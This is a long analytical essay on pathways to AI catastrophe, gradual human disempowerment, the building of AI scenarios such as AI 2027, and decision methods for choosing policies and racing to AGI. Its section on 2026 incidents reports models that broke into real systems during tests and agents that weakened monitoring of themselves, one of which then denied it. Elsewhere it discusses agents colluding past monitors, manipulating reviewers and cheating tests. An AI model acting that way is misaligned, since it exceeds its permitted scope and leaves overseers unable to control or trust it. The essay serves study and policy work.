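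They also see an advantage over the single-system pathway, because visible transactions between agents may be easier to regulate than the hidden reasoning of one AGI. That is plausible for payments and permissions, but less so when agents collude without exchanging messages, since every visible transaction may look normal.

The layers offer less protection if they share a flaw. If each of four layers independently misses 20% of serious failures, only 0.16% get past all four. But one shared flaw, such as a bug in the model that both the agents and their monitors use, could defeat every layer. If that happens in 5% of cases, the network misses at least 5% of serious failures, however good the layers are otherwise.

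Deposits deter cheating only if agents are likely enough to be caught. An agent that deposits $1,000 and can gain $150 by cheating should expect to profit unless monitors catch it more than 15% of the time. Cahyono's agents also responded weakly to penalties. An unexplained loss of ten points for each violation had no significant effect in any of the three models. That loss only cancelled the reward for a correct verdict, however, so a larger penalty might have worked better.

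Human approval also takes a lot of labour. If a network makes a million transactions a day and 1% need approval, reviewing those 10,000 transactions at five minutes each takes about 104 people working eight-hour days, and ten times as many if the network grows tenfold. Tomašev and colleagues accept that agents could overwhelm or manipulate their human reviewers, that every useful connection to the outside world is a possible leak, and that whoever captures the central infrastructure could switch off the protections or turn them against others.

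### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control of society even if every AI system works properly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people. People have some deliberate control as voters and customers, but they also have influence because employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. AI could weaken all of these needs without anyone trying to seize power.

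Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does most of the work, workers earn less, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want. AI systems could also produce and select more of what people read and watch, and harmful ideas could spread even if they ruined the communities that held them.

The argument about governments is the strongest of the three, because it has a partial precedent. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. If workers and their spending provide 80% of a government's revenue, a month-long general strike that stopped this income would cost the government nearly 7% of a year's revenue. If they provide only 10%, because the rest comes from taxes on AI companies, the same strike would cost it less than 1%. People could still vote, but they would have lost one way to put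 pressure on the government.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people remain rich but have less and less say, and a worse one, in which they can't afford land, energy or food because AI businesses outbid them. They think the process would be hard to resist. A company that insists on having humans make decisions may lose to one that doesn't, and a country may fear the same. AI could help security forces predict and prevent unrest. Solving one problem can also worsen another. For example, if the government supports everyone who has lost a job, people become more dependent on a government that already needs them less.

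An obedient dominant system could make human work unnecessary, and so could a network of specialists. Narrow tools would do it more slowly, because people would still have to connect them. The process may be hardest to stop on the component pathway, because there is no single developer to regulate or release to delay. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore predicts that much of the protection will come downstream, from how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

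There is little direct evidence so far. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, found that some people asked for complete scripts for personal decisions and appeared to follow them word for word. Conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time in data from user feedback, but the cause is unclear, and people who leave feedback may not be typical. The study is about individuals' beliefs and choices. Someone can rely too much on an assistant and still have a job, a vote and money to spend, so such reliance is at most a small part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

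"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring how much influence people still have, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening human control, and finding ways to keep whole societies, not just individual AI systems, aligned with what people want. But it says that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human influence.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out much of how societies change. In these scenarios, feedback loops only make matters worse, and people mostly watch. But people have organised against the effects of new technology before, as when English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled and may organise better. The European Union may also adopt AI differently from the United States or China because it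 protects workers more strongly. Fear of AI could cause a political upheaval before AI is capable enough to justify it, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

Part of this criticism is unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They allow that people might resist, but claim that resistance would fail. Refuting that claim would require showing that resistance changes the course of AI, and American protests against data centres provide an early test.

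The protests have grown quickly. In *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, Stan (2026) reports that the number of opposition groups had doubled to 833, and that they blocked or delayed about as much in the first three months of 2026 as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives a lower figure for the following three months, 45 projects worth $68 billion. Communities passed 173 moratoriums on new data centres in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025.

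Construction has continued anyway. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports that the United States may add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, with nearly half of it already at an advanced stage. An order by New York's governor has delayed nearly one gigawatt, about 2% of the planned addition.

Jedlička is right that people don't just watch, but they haven't yet changed the overall course. The test is still incomplete, because data centres take years to build and most of the moratoriums are recent. It is also indirect, since someone who doesn't want a data centre nearby may be happy to let AI make decisions at work. Resistance to AI making those decisions would be more relevant.

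Differences between countries could slow the process down without ending it. Suppose two equal-sized economies separate, and the one that relies on AI grows by 5% a year while the one that keeps people in charge grows by 2%. The slower economy's share of their combined output falls from 50% to about 36% after 20 years and 19% after 50. It would still have decades to show that its approach works or to negotiate common rules. With a much larger growth gap, it would have only a few years. Jedlička also accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval.

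### Misuse and haste with narrow tools

Misuse is the clearest case where making AI obey its user doesn't help. A tool for finding software flaws may work as its makers intended when a criminal uses it to attack a hospital. Protection can come from restricting access to the tool, having it refuse dangerous requests, or repairing the flaws first. A narrow tool may be worse at refusing than a general one, because a program trained only on code can't distinguish a hospital's network from a practice network or infer what its user intends.

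Competition makes accidents more likely because it shortens testing. Suppose a new targeting system has 40 serious faults, and each month of testing finds half of those that remain. After six months, there is probably at most one left. If the armed forces deploy the system after two months because a rival is making progress, there are ten left. The number of copies matters as much as the number of faults, because 10,000 drones with the same software can make the same mistake, such as taking a bus for a military truck, on the same day.

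Accidents with narrow tools are usually easier to recover from than losing control of a dominant system, because a narrow tool doesn't plan ways to stop people from repairing it. The main exception is an accident that starts a nuclear war.

Narrow tools can also reduce human control gradually. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control in armed forces may go unnoticed until people have given up their authority, and suggests tracking changes over long periods. For example, if officers used to reject 10% of a system's recommendations and now reject 0.1%, the system may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking. Commanders could find out which by adding deliberately bad recommendations during exercises and counting how many the officers catch.

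### What incidents in 2026 revealed

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had instructions saying that the exercise was simulated, but a configuration mistake had given them internet access. Anthropic concluded that they had paid too little attention to signs that their targets were real, and found no attempt to hide what they had done. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring of their own behaviour. One agent then denied having done so.

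These cases are evidence for the early links in the single-system pathway's chain: capable models sometimes do things their developers don't want, and an agent can interfere with the safeguards meant to catch it. Neither company reported that its models had tried to gain lasting power, and people were able to investigate and respond, so the cases are not evidence for the later links. OpenAI thought its agents might simply have been too persistent, though it had no satisfying explanation.

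The cases are weaker evidence about networks, because they didn't depend on agents working together. But Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Buying agents from several developers may therefore provide less independent protection than it appears to.

The break-ins are most relevant to the narrow-tool pathway, even though the models were general. The testers wanted to measure hacking ability, but one mistake in the set-up led to a real attack. A narrower tool would probably have done the same, and would have been even less able to notice that its target was real. Developers and governments racing to build such tools have to test them often, so the tests need as much protection as the finished products.

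| Danger | Most serious on | Common to all pathways? | Warning signs | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of control over a dominant system | Single-system pathway | No | Models behave differently when they detect a test, or interfere with monitoring | Limits on autonomy and access, independent tests, reliable shutdown, slower development |
| Collusion between agents | Component pathway | No | Prices stay high without a clear reason; agents skip checks on each other | Different models and goals, more competitors, rules that agents can follow |
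| Cascading failure | Component pathway | No | The same error appears in many agents; transactions rise suddenly | Circuit breakers, checks that fail independently |
| Unclear responsibility | Component pathway | No | Investigators can't trace harm to an owner | Secure identities, complete records, shared liability, insurance |
| Gradual disempowerment | Component pathway | Yes | Wages and taxes on workers shrink in importance; people stop overruling AI | Measures of human influence, human decision rights, limits on AI's influence |
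| Misuse | Narrow-tool race | Yes | More people can carry out attacks that used to need experts | Restricted access, refusal of dangerous requests, faster repair of weaknesses |
| Accidents from hurried deployment | Narrow-tool race | Yes | Testing periods shrink when a rival advances | Minimum testing periods, isolated test environments, gradual release |

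## How are such scenarios built, and how far can they be trusted?

Planners use scenarios partly because forecasts about AI have been poor. Convergence Analysis, an AI scenario research group, cites a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus in which predictions about AI only narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament on existential risks, AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) debated for months, but their views on AI did not converge. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, but there is no record of other civilisations building AI more capable than themselves.

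A set of scenarios replaces the single prediction with several possible futures, and planners can check a policy against each.

### Three ways to build them

The simplest method is to combine two uncertainties. Suppose a ministry doesn't know whether AI progress will be fast or slow, or whether one developer or many will lead. Combining the two possibilities for each gives four futures. This is better than considering the uncertainties separately, because they can interact. For example, most people would want AGI to arrive later if making it safe is hard, but they might want it sooner if making it safe is easy, because the benefits would also come sooner.

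A grid soon becomes unmanageable as more uncertainties are added. Hua and Belfield, whose work Convergence Analysis reviews, studied how well EU competition law would cope with different kinds of AI development. Their variables had 486 combinations, too many to analyse individually, so they mostly examined each variable separately, which left out the interactions between them.

Analysts can use morphological analysis to handle larger numbers of variables. They give each variable a few possible settings, list every combination and remove the inconsistent ones. Nine yes-or-no variables have 2^9 = 512 combinations. If two particular settings of different variables can't occur together, a quarter of the combinations are removed, which leaves 384. A similar rule about two other variables leaves 288. After applying more rules like these, analysts sort the remaining combinations into a few types.

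A writer can also produce one detailed forecast, as Kokotajlo and colleagues did in *AI 2027*. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They couldn't just pick the most likely event at each step, because a story without surprises would be unrealistic. A surprise with a 3% chance each month is never the most likely event that month, but it has a 67% chance of happening at least once within three years.

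The dates in such a story can be hard to change. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing but had moved later by the time they published. Lifland says shifting the story by a year would have taken a lot of work, so the published timeline forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning and did not determine the plot.

### A survey from 2022

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) combines morphological analysis with a survey. It divides the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as capability and international governance, with 47 possible conditions and 15,116,544 combinations. That total actually corresponds to 46 conditions, the number given in the paper's results. The survey drew 42 responses on the conditions' impact and 79 on their likelihood. Many respondents found impact harder to judge.

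| Dimension | Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Low | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Capability | Moderate | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Capability | AI ecology | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Capability | AGI | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Diffusion | Decentralised | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Diffusion | Multipolar | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Diffusion | Centralised | 0.38 | 0.75 |

The idea of an "AI ecology", a collection of interacting systems, is based on Drexler's services model, so it is close to the component pathway. Respondents rated an AI ecology more likely than AGI and much less disruptive. They also rated a "multipolar" outcome, in which leading companies in several countries have advanced AI, more likely than a "centralised" one, in which a single laboratory or government programme has it.

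These scores are not probabilities, although Kilian and colleagues sometimes write them as percentages. The likelihood scores add up to 2.06 for capability and 1.53 for diffusion. Respondents rated each condition separately, and more than one can come true, since an AI ecology could exist first and AGI later. The dates also overlap, with one condition covering advanced AI before 2040 and another covering 2035 to 2070. Dividing the 0.66 for an AI ecology by 2.06 to get 32% doesn't give its probability either, because that assumes exactly one of the four conditions will occur.

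The ranking is more meaningful than the numbers, but it may depend on wording. *Definitions for Conditions*, a document with nearly the same list, has "High Narrow" in place of "AI ecology" and limits the category to domain-specific systems. Someone who expects networks of versatile agents could rate "AI ecology" high but "High Narrow" low.

A more serious problem arises in the next step of the analysis, where Kilian and colleagues scored two conditions together by averaging their scores. AGI (0.51) and a competitive, moderately fast takeoff (0.55) got a combined likelihood of 0.53, but two conditions together can't be more likely than either one. If the scores were probabilities and the conditions were independent, the chance of both would be 28%.

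A clustering program then sorted 1,120 such pairs into four groups, which became four scenarios. One describes a network of agents like Drexler's, and another a fast, centralised takeoff. Users of such programs choose the number of groups, so getting four isn't evidence that there are four natural types of future. Convergence Analysis adds that the groups are only as predictive as the experts' opinions.

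### What newer surveys add

The largest recent effort is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, which answers new questions in waves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Even so, most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions of imminent superintelligence.

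Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. Much uncertainty would therefore remain even if the experts settled all their disagreements.

The panel also considered three scenarios for 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that the world most resembled "rapid progress", 28% to choose "slow progress" and the rest to choose "moderate". *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that the institute reported these expected shares as the chances of each scenario. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" would give the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will, though their beliefs are very different.

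The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (June 2026) described the first wave in which panellists updated an earlier answer. The question was about AI's impact on society by 2040. Repeating questions should make it easier to see how quickly expert opinion responds to events.

### Five scenarios and ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published its scenarios in July 2025. CFG's *The future of AI* arranges them by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several control advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings.

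| Scenario | Main development | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI stops improving quickly, and cheaper models spread | A calm slump in investment; widespread misuse of open models |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate | A thriving market for agents; companies use Europe's dependence against it |
| Diplomacy | An AI escapes its developer's control, and states cooperate | A global licensing system; a pause that breaks down |
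| Arms race | The United States and China start large state projects | War over Taiwan; a tense balance between three blocs |
| Take-off | AI takes over AI research | Abundance under AI management; loss of human control |

The scenarios came from a morphological analysis. CFG started with 25 parameters and kept nine, leaving out those it considered mainly causes of others, such as public backlash, or results of others, such as job losses. It treated the nine as yes-or-no questions, discarded combinations of answers it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. Twenty outside experts then commented on drafts. CFG chose not to say how likely each scenario was.

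Some of the discarded combinations were close to contradictions. Without an international agreement, for instance, an American company can't be a year ahead of every competitor while the United States is less than a year ahead of China. Other exclusions depended on CFG's judgement. It ruled out an escalating state race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought AI would probably not become such a high priority for national security in that case. This removes a large part of the narrow-tool pathway before any scenario is written. CFG also left out futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. It did not consider these unlikely, but thought misuse mattered more for policy. A future missing from the list is therefore not necessarily improbable.

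### How the dates look in late 2026

The "Plateau" scenario has held up worst. In it, AI progress has nearly stopped by late 2026 because of a shortage of good training data and a lack of investment. Specialised agents are useful, but general ones still lose track during long tasks.

In reality, the best agent's success rate on freelance projects rose about sixteenfold in a year, and companies were still spending heavily on chips and data centres. Investors did become more nervous. *24/7 Wall St.* reported in December 2026 that an index of chip shares had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. That fall is not yet the investment drought that "Plateau" describes.

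Other parts of the scenario were more accurate. CFG expected coding agents to be routine by mid-2026, AI systems to keep finding ways to cheat automated tests, and businesses to take years to integrate AI into complex work. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in one quarter, which suggests faster adoption than CFG expected, but sales don't show how far customers have reorganised their work. Progress didn't stall when CFG expected, though it could still do so later, perhaps for the reasons CFG gave.

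The other scenarios have mixed records too. In "Take-off", AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic development inside leading companies by mid-2026, although overall innovation is only 1.5 times as fast. That is fairly close to METR's later estimate for Anthropic, though the two use different measures. In "Big AI", Chinese companies are more than a year behind by early 2027, whereas the AI Futures Project put the gap at about seven months in 2026. In "Arms race", China merges its AI companies into a state consortium in late 2026, but the AI Futures Project had seen no sign of this by its latest review. The scenario also includes a secret American project, which is harder to check.

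### The record of AI 2027

*AI 2027* has two published self-assessments of its predictions, which express actual progress as a percentage of the pace in the story. At 75%, an event 24 months into the story would happen after 32 months in reality.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that quantities such as benchmark scores and research speed-ups were advancing at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, and judged most qualitative predictions to be on schedule. The later review put the pace at 70–90%. The table includes results from both.

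| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's margin over domestic rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
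| China's gap behind the best American models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China pools its AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |

For the single-system pathway, the most important wrong prediction is the size of the lead between American companies, because a smaller lead gives rivals a better chance of keeping up. The writers also no longer think that companies had reached the story's level of security by mid-2026.

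The headline percentages depend on how the graders combine the predictions. In the first grading, averaging within categories gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule, which raised the second average. The result for one measure also depends on which version of the forecast is used. The length of coding task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of the original model's central forecast, but only 0.66 times the pace shown in a graph the team had published, which contained an error.

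The rise from 65% to 70–90% is also an imperfect measure of acceleration. For the later review, the team dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the big miss on SWE-bench, and changed how it graded AI's effect on research speed.

Outsiders can check some of this work. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project, has a page for each prediction with evidence for and against it. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", is often cited as a success. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. But the blog's author, Scott Alexander, also helped write *AI 2027*, so his assessment isn't independent.

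The writers' forecasts have moved both later and earlier. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting group that worked on the original timelines, reports that three of the writers moved towards later dates during 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. These are large changes for people who follow the evidence closely, so any single date in the story is uncertain.

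So far, events have mainly tested *AI 2027*'s more ordinary predictions of better coding agents, more revenue and bigger data centres. Its distinctive claims are about later developments, including a jump from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, and AI systems that pass their own goals on to their successors. Accurate predictions about revenue in 2025 are only weak evidence for those later claims.

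### How scenarios mislead

Detail makes a scenario easier to believe but less likely to be true. If a scenario depends on ten developments, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is 11%. With five developments, it is 33%. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked other forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave a higher probability, even though its question required both events.

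Lifland acknowledges this trade-off. The team put the probability of the particular goals their fictional AI develops at perhaps 10% or 20%, and chose them because a concrete story needs specific goals. Lifland also says that a scenario feels more real to readers than an abstract argument. That helps the writers communicate, but it also means that a reader's conviction is a poor guide to how likely the scenario is.

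Separate scenarios can also share the same assumptions. In both *AI 2027* and CFG's "Arms race", China steals an American company's model weights in 2027. This agreement is not independent confirmation, because Kokotajlo and Lifland advised CFG, which also used the computing forecast from *AI 2027* as an upper limit for its own. CFG excluded people from industry to avoid commercial influence, but several of its advisers came from organisations that read and cite each other's work.

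Wider surveys reduce this problem but don't remove it. Kilian and colleagues recruited some respondents through forums on AI alignment and conferences on existential risk. Even forecasters who work separately can make the same mistake. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, participants expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. Like *AI 2027*, they were too optimistic about this benchmark, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

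Another weakness of neat categories is that the real world can fit several at once. In late 2026, a few closely matched companies sell general models that customers run in teams of agents, and some of those models are also strong hacking tools. Planners could see this as the early stage of the single-system pathway, as the component pathway, or as a race on narrow tools. A ministry that waits until it is clear which scenario it is in may miss the chance to make useful decisions.

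### Can an inaccurate scenario still help?

A scenario can be useful even if it never happens, because it can lead readers to discover something true about their own situation. For example, officials at a European tax office might read CFG's ending in which American AI companies threaten to leave Europe, check their own systems, and find that every one of them depends on a single American model.

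Writing a scenario can also reveal gaps in a plan. The *AI 2027* team tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment takes much longer than a pause of two or three months, but they couldn't find a realistic series of political events that allowed enough time. Such a series may exist, but anyone proposing a longer pause has to find it. Similarly, CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict until its reviewers persuaded it that a long standoff was also plausible.

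Scenarios can also help researchers choose better questions. Much of *AI 2027* depends on whether progress accelerates once AI can do research as well as people. In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely progress is to become more than three times as fast if AI matches top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Such an estimate is more useful than a probability for the whole scenario, because people can update it as evidence on each part comes in.

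These examples show that scenarios can change what people notice, but not that they improve decisions. CFG accepts that foresight for governing new technologies still lacks standard methods, and neither it nor Convergence Analysis reports a trial that compares decisions made with and without scenarios. Researchers could run one by giving some policy teams a set of scenarios and others a factual briefing of the same length, asking both for a plan, and then testing the plans against developments that neither group had seen.

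## How should people choose when they do not know which pathway is coming?

A policy that works well on one pathway can do harm on another. Suppose a government has three policies to choose from. It could centralise development by merging the country's leading AI projects. It could write rules for interacting systems, such as secure identities for agents and shared liability for the harm they cause. Or it could preserve its options by paying for measurement, security and emergency powers, and putting off any step it couldn't reverse.

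The table gives each policy a hypothetical payoff under each pathway. Centralised development does best if one system would have dominated anyway, because officials then have a single project to supervise. It does worst if general capability arises in a network outside that project. The rules suit a network but do little to restrain a dominant system.

| Policy | Single system | Components | Tool race | Average | Worst result | Largest regret |
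|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised development | 8 | −4 | −2 | 0.67 | −4 | 12 |
| Rules for interacting systems | −2 | 8 | 4 | 3.33 | −2 | 10 |
| Preserving options | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Preserving options at a higher cost | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

### Expected value, worst cases and regret

The most common approach is to multiply each of a policy's payoffs by the probability of that pathway and add up the results. This gives the policy's expected value. If the pathways are equally likely, the expected value is the average payoff, and preserving options comes first with 4, ahead of the rules with 3.33 and centralised development with 0.67. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if they were maximising an expected value. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954)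 extended this to cases where the probabilities are only personal judgements.

Any probability for an event with no precedent is hard to defend. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method that needs no probabilities, which is to choose the policy whose worst result is least bad. Preserving options wins again, with a worst result of 3. This method makes sense against an opponent who will exploit any weakness, but it ignores all other results. It would favour a policy that scores 3.1 on every pathway over one that scores 3, 100 and 100.

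In 1951 Savage suggested judging a policy by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for the pathway that comes about. On the component pathway, the rules have the best score, 8, and centralised development scores −4, so its regret is 12. Under minimax regret, the government chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 12 for centralised development, 10 for the rules and 4 for preserving options, so the government would choose to preserve options.

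### When the methods disagree

So far all the methods favour the same policy, so the government doesn't have to decide which method is right. If preserving options costs more than expected, lowering its payoff by 2 on every pathway, its average payoff falls to 2, below the rules' 3.33. Its largest regret rises to 6, but that is still the lowest of any policy, and its worst result is still better than any other policy's worst. Expected value would then favour the rules, while worst-case choice and minimax regret would still favour preserving options.

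Different probabilities wouldn't remove the disagreement. The lower payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 are exactly halfway between those of the other two policies, so no set of probabilities can give preserving options a higher expected value than both. A government that maximised expected value would therefore never have a reason to prefer it. One that minimised regret would still choose it, because that rule doesn't use probabilities. The payoffs don't determine whether protection against a large mistake is worth giving up 1.33 points on average.

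Each method also has a weakness in this example. The result of using equal probabilities depends on how planners divide up the future. If they split the single-system pathway into company-led and government-led versions, and gave all four pathways equal weight, the two single-system versions would have a combined probability of 50%. Centralised development would then have the highest expected value, 2.5, although nothing about the world had changed.

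Minimax regret can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose an official adds a crash weapons programme that scores 14 in a tool race and −10 on the other two pathways. It is the worst policy by every method. But 14 is now the best score in a tool race, so the largest regret of preserving options rises from 6 to 13, while that of the rules stays at 10. Under minimax regret, the government should now switch to the rules because of a proposal it has already rejected. In 1954 the mathematician John Milnor listed individually reasonable conditions for a good method and proved that no method can meet them all.

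People who seem to disagree about how to choose may disagree about how bad the worst outcome would be, so re-examining the payoffs may help more than arguing about the method. The rules score only −2 on the single-system pathway, but if people permanently lost control of a dominant system, the true payoff could be far lower. If it were below −6, preserving options would have the higher expected value too, even at its higher cost.

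### Improving a policy, and waiting to learn more

Robust decision making starts with the policies and looks for the conditions in which each one fails. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described the approach for RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts simulate each policy in thousands of possible futures, find what the failures have in common, revise the policy to address it, and test it again. The aim is a robust policy, which does acceptably well on every pathway even if it is not the best on any.

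Suppose that, in the example, the component pathway and the tool race are equally likely. Centralised development then has a negative expected value if the probability of the single-system pathway is below 27%, and the rules have a negative expected value if it is above 75%. The government may not know the exact probability, but it can ask whether it is confident that the probability is above 27%, or that it is below 75%.

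It can also improve the rules. Suppose an emergency power to stop dangerous training raises their payoff on the single-system pathway from −2 to 3 and lowers it by 1 on each of the others. The new payoffs are 3, 7 and 3, which are at least as good on every pathway as those of the costlier version of preserving options. The improved rules have a higher average, a better worst-case result and a lower maximum regret, so the methods now all rank them above that version.

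Option value is the benefit of being able to decide later, with more information. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for land development. Flooding a valley can't be undone, so leaving it alone for a year keeps both choices open. Waiting is therefore worth something even to a person who doesn't mind risk.

That value depends on learning something in time to use it. If the government knew the pathway before choosing, it could always pick the best policy, and its average payoff would be 6.67. Suppose waiting lowers the payoff by 1 point on every pathway. If a clear sign arrives in time, the government averages 5.67. If none does, it has to fall back on the original rules and averages 2.33. Adopting the rules now averages 3.33, so waiting is better only if the chance of a timely sign is above 30%. A government that waits without paying anyone to look for such signs still loses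 the point and gains little from the delay.

### Policies that change the pathway

All these calculations assume that people's actions don't affect which pathway comes, just as taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Savage's theory requires this independence. But AI pathways consist largely of what governments and companies do. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* allows for this by using a separate set of probabilities for each action.

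Suppose a merged national project leads other countries to start crash programmes in cyber tools and weapons. If this raises the probability of a tool race to 60% and leaves 20% for each of the other pathways, the expected value of centralised development falls from 0.67 to −0.4. But the merged project might instead succeed in building the dominant system. If the single-system pathway has a 60% probability, the expected value rises to 3.6. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the government has to predict how other countries will react before it can use them to choose.

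### Should a country race to AGI?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is against a country's own interests, even if it would probably win. By their definition, a country races to AGI if its AI policy mainly aims to get there before anyone else.

The case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. Many influential people accept these assumptions. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race. Supporters add that racing would bring the benefits of good AI sooner, and that safety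 researchers need capable models both to study and to help with the research.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the disagreement in payoff tables, combined here. The last row, calculated from their numbers, shows how far a country's restraint would have to lower a rival's chance of racing to be worthwhile, assuming that chance is 90% if the country races.

| Result for the country | Racing supporters' view | With more of the risks counted | With doubts about a decisive advantage |
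|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restraint pays if the rival's chance of racing falls below | 27% | 57% | 60% |

If the supporters are right, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer neither racing to both racing.

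Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race because they think a race increases several separate risks. Even if developers solved alignment, so that AI did what they intended, people could still misuse it, countries could still start a war to stop a rival, and societies could still fail to keep up with the changes. Laws and treaties take time, and faster AI progress does little to speed them up. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study models at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Much of that research consists of tests for danger, which are of little use if a developer won't stop after a bad result.

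They also doubt that the winner would gain as much as supporters expect. A country might have to be many steps ahead of its rivals to dominate them, and rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. An intelligence explosion could give one country a large lead, but it would also make losing control more likely, and a government gains no strategic advantage from AI it can't control.

These changes don't quite defeat the case for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the last column, because a country does equally well by racing or not if its rival holds back. They meant their numbers to show only the order of the outcomes, which includes this tie. But racing still does better if the rival races, so a country that couldn't influence its rival would have no reason to hold back.

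Their argument therefore depends on influence, and it is more persuasive here. Rivals watch each other for years and adjust, so the rival's 90% chance of racing isn't fixed. On their numbers, restraint is the better choice if it lowers that chance to below 60%. Most of the difference between this threshold and the supporters' 27% comes from counting more of the risks. Doubts about a decisive advantage add only three percentage points, so someone who thinks AGI would bring total dominance could still accept most of the case against racing.

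A race can also start because each side expects one. Suppose racing alone is slightly worse than mutual restraint, at 2.5 instead of 3. A government should then hold back if it thinks its rival has a 30% chance of racing, and race if it thinks the chance is 40%. If it sees the rival build a large secret data centre and raises its estimate from 30% to 40%, it starts its own programme. The rival sees that programme and starts one too, even if the data centre was for weather forecasting.

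In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought a race could still be avoided. Governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published the weights of many leading models. Some of that still holds. Chinese companies publish strong models, and the AI Futures Project had seen no sign of China merging its AI programmes. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count trying to slow down competitors as part of racing, and the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies is an attempt to do that.

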